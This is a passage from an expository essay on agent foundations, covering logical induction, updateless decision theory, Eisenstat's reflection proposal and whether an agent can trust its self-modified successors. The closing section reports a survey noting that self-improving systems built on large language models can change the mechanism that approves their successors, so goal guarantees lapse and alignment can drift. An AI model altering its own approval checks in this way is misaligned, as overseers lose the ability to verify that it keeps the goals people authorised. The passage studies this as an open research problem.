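Demski and colleagues see logical induction as a starting point for a more realistic tiling theorem, but it does not combine easily with updateless decision theory (UDT). An updateless agent judges its actions by its prior, and a logical inductor's early credences are very poor. Demski and colleagues would like such an agent to act as if it had updated whenever doing so benefits it. Suppose Omega uses a coin of unknown bias and first shows the agent some practice tosses. If Omega predicts only what the agent would do after seeing those tosses, the agent should estimate the bias from them and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages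 over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay. Nobody yet knows how to get the same behaviour when the agent learns by calculating.

Another difficulty is that a logical inductor gives credences to only finitely many sentences at a time, and a sentence listing all its later credences would be too long to be among them. In an appendix, Demski and colleagues describe Sam Eisenstat's proposal for extending its credences to such sentences. Let Q be a complete list of the credences the inductor might have on some later day. Eisenstat requires that, supposing Q will be its list on that day, the inductor now gives every sentence φ the credence that φ has in Q. This is the function form of Reflection. He also requires its present credence in φ to equal the weighted average of its possible credences in φ on the next day, which is the expectation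 form. The inductor rounds its credences so that only finitely many lists are possible on each day, which makes the average a finite sum.

An agent can meet these requirements in an unhelpful way by being certain that its prices will not change, which makes the average trivially equal to its present credence. The prices must change if the agent is to learn anything, and when they do, it has to update on an event to which it gave probability zero. Demski and colleagues conclude that Eisenstat's proposal needs further conditions. They also suggest replacing the sum with an integral over small neighbourhoods of price lists, which makes rounding unnecessary. Their printed formula should divide this integral by the volume of the neighbourhoods, because otherwise it shrinks to zero as they do.

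Eisenstat's construction also starts from credences that are only finitely additive. This causes no problem on any fixed future day, because the agent then has only finitely many possible price lists. But this reasoning doesn't apply if the agent keeps thinking until some condition is met, with no limit on how long that takes, as with the unlimited series of questions in Dubins's example.

### Longer lines of successors

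*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies an agent that revises itself many times, adopting each proposed modification only after verifying it. Programs whose behaviour depends on their own descriptions create a gap in this verification that better performance measures cannot close. The remedy is to limit how long each evaluation may take and to allow only finitely many proposals. These limits help with verification, but even a short list of proposals could include the one-line edit that Dubins's agent would like to make.

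*Coherent Care* raises the possibility that a later self uses concepts the earlier one lacked, and treats this as important for trust between people and AI systems. The essay suggests that superconditioning can represent almost any change of belief as learning, provided that no probability rises from zero. Diaconis and Zabell's condition is stricter when there are infinitely many possibilities, so superconditioning may not be able to account for a successor's opinions even if its predecessor gave no possibility zero probability.

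The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that when systems built on large language models improve themselves, they can also change the mechanism that selects and approves their successors. Guarantees established for the old mechanism, including that it keeps the goals people authorised, then need to be checked again for the new one. The survey cites evidence that alignment-related outcomes can shift over a limited number of updates. It lists as an open question what happens when such systems revise and reuse their improvement mechanisms over much longer sequences of updates.
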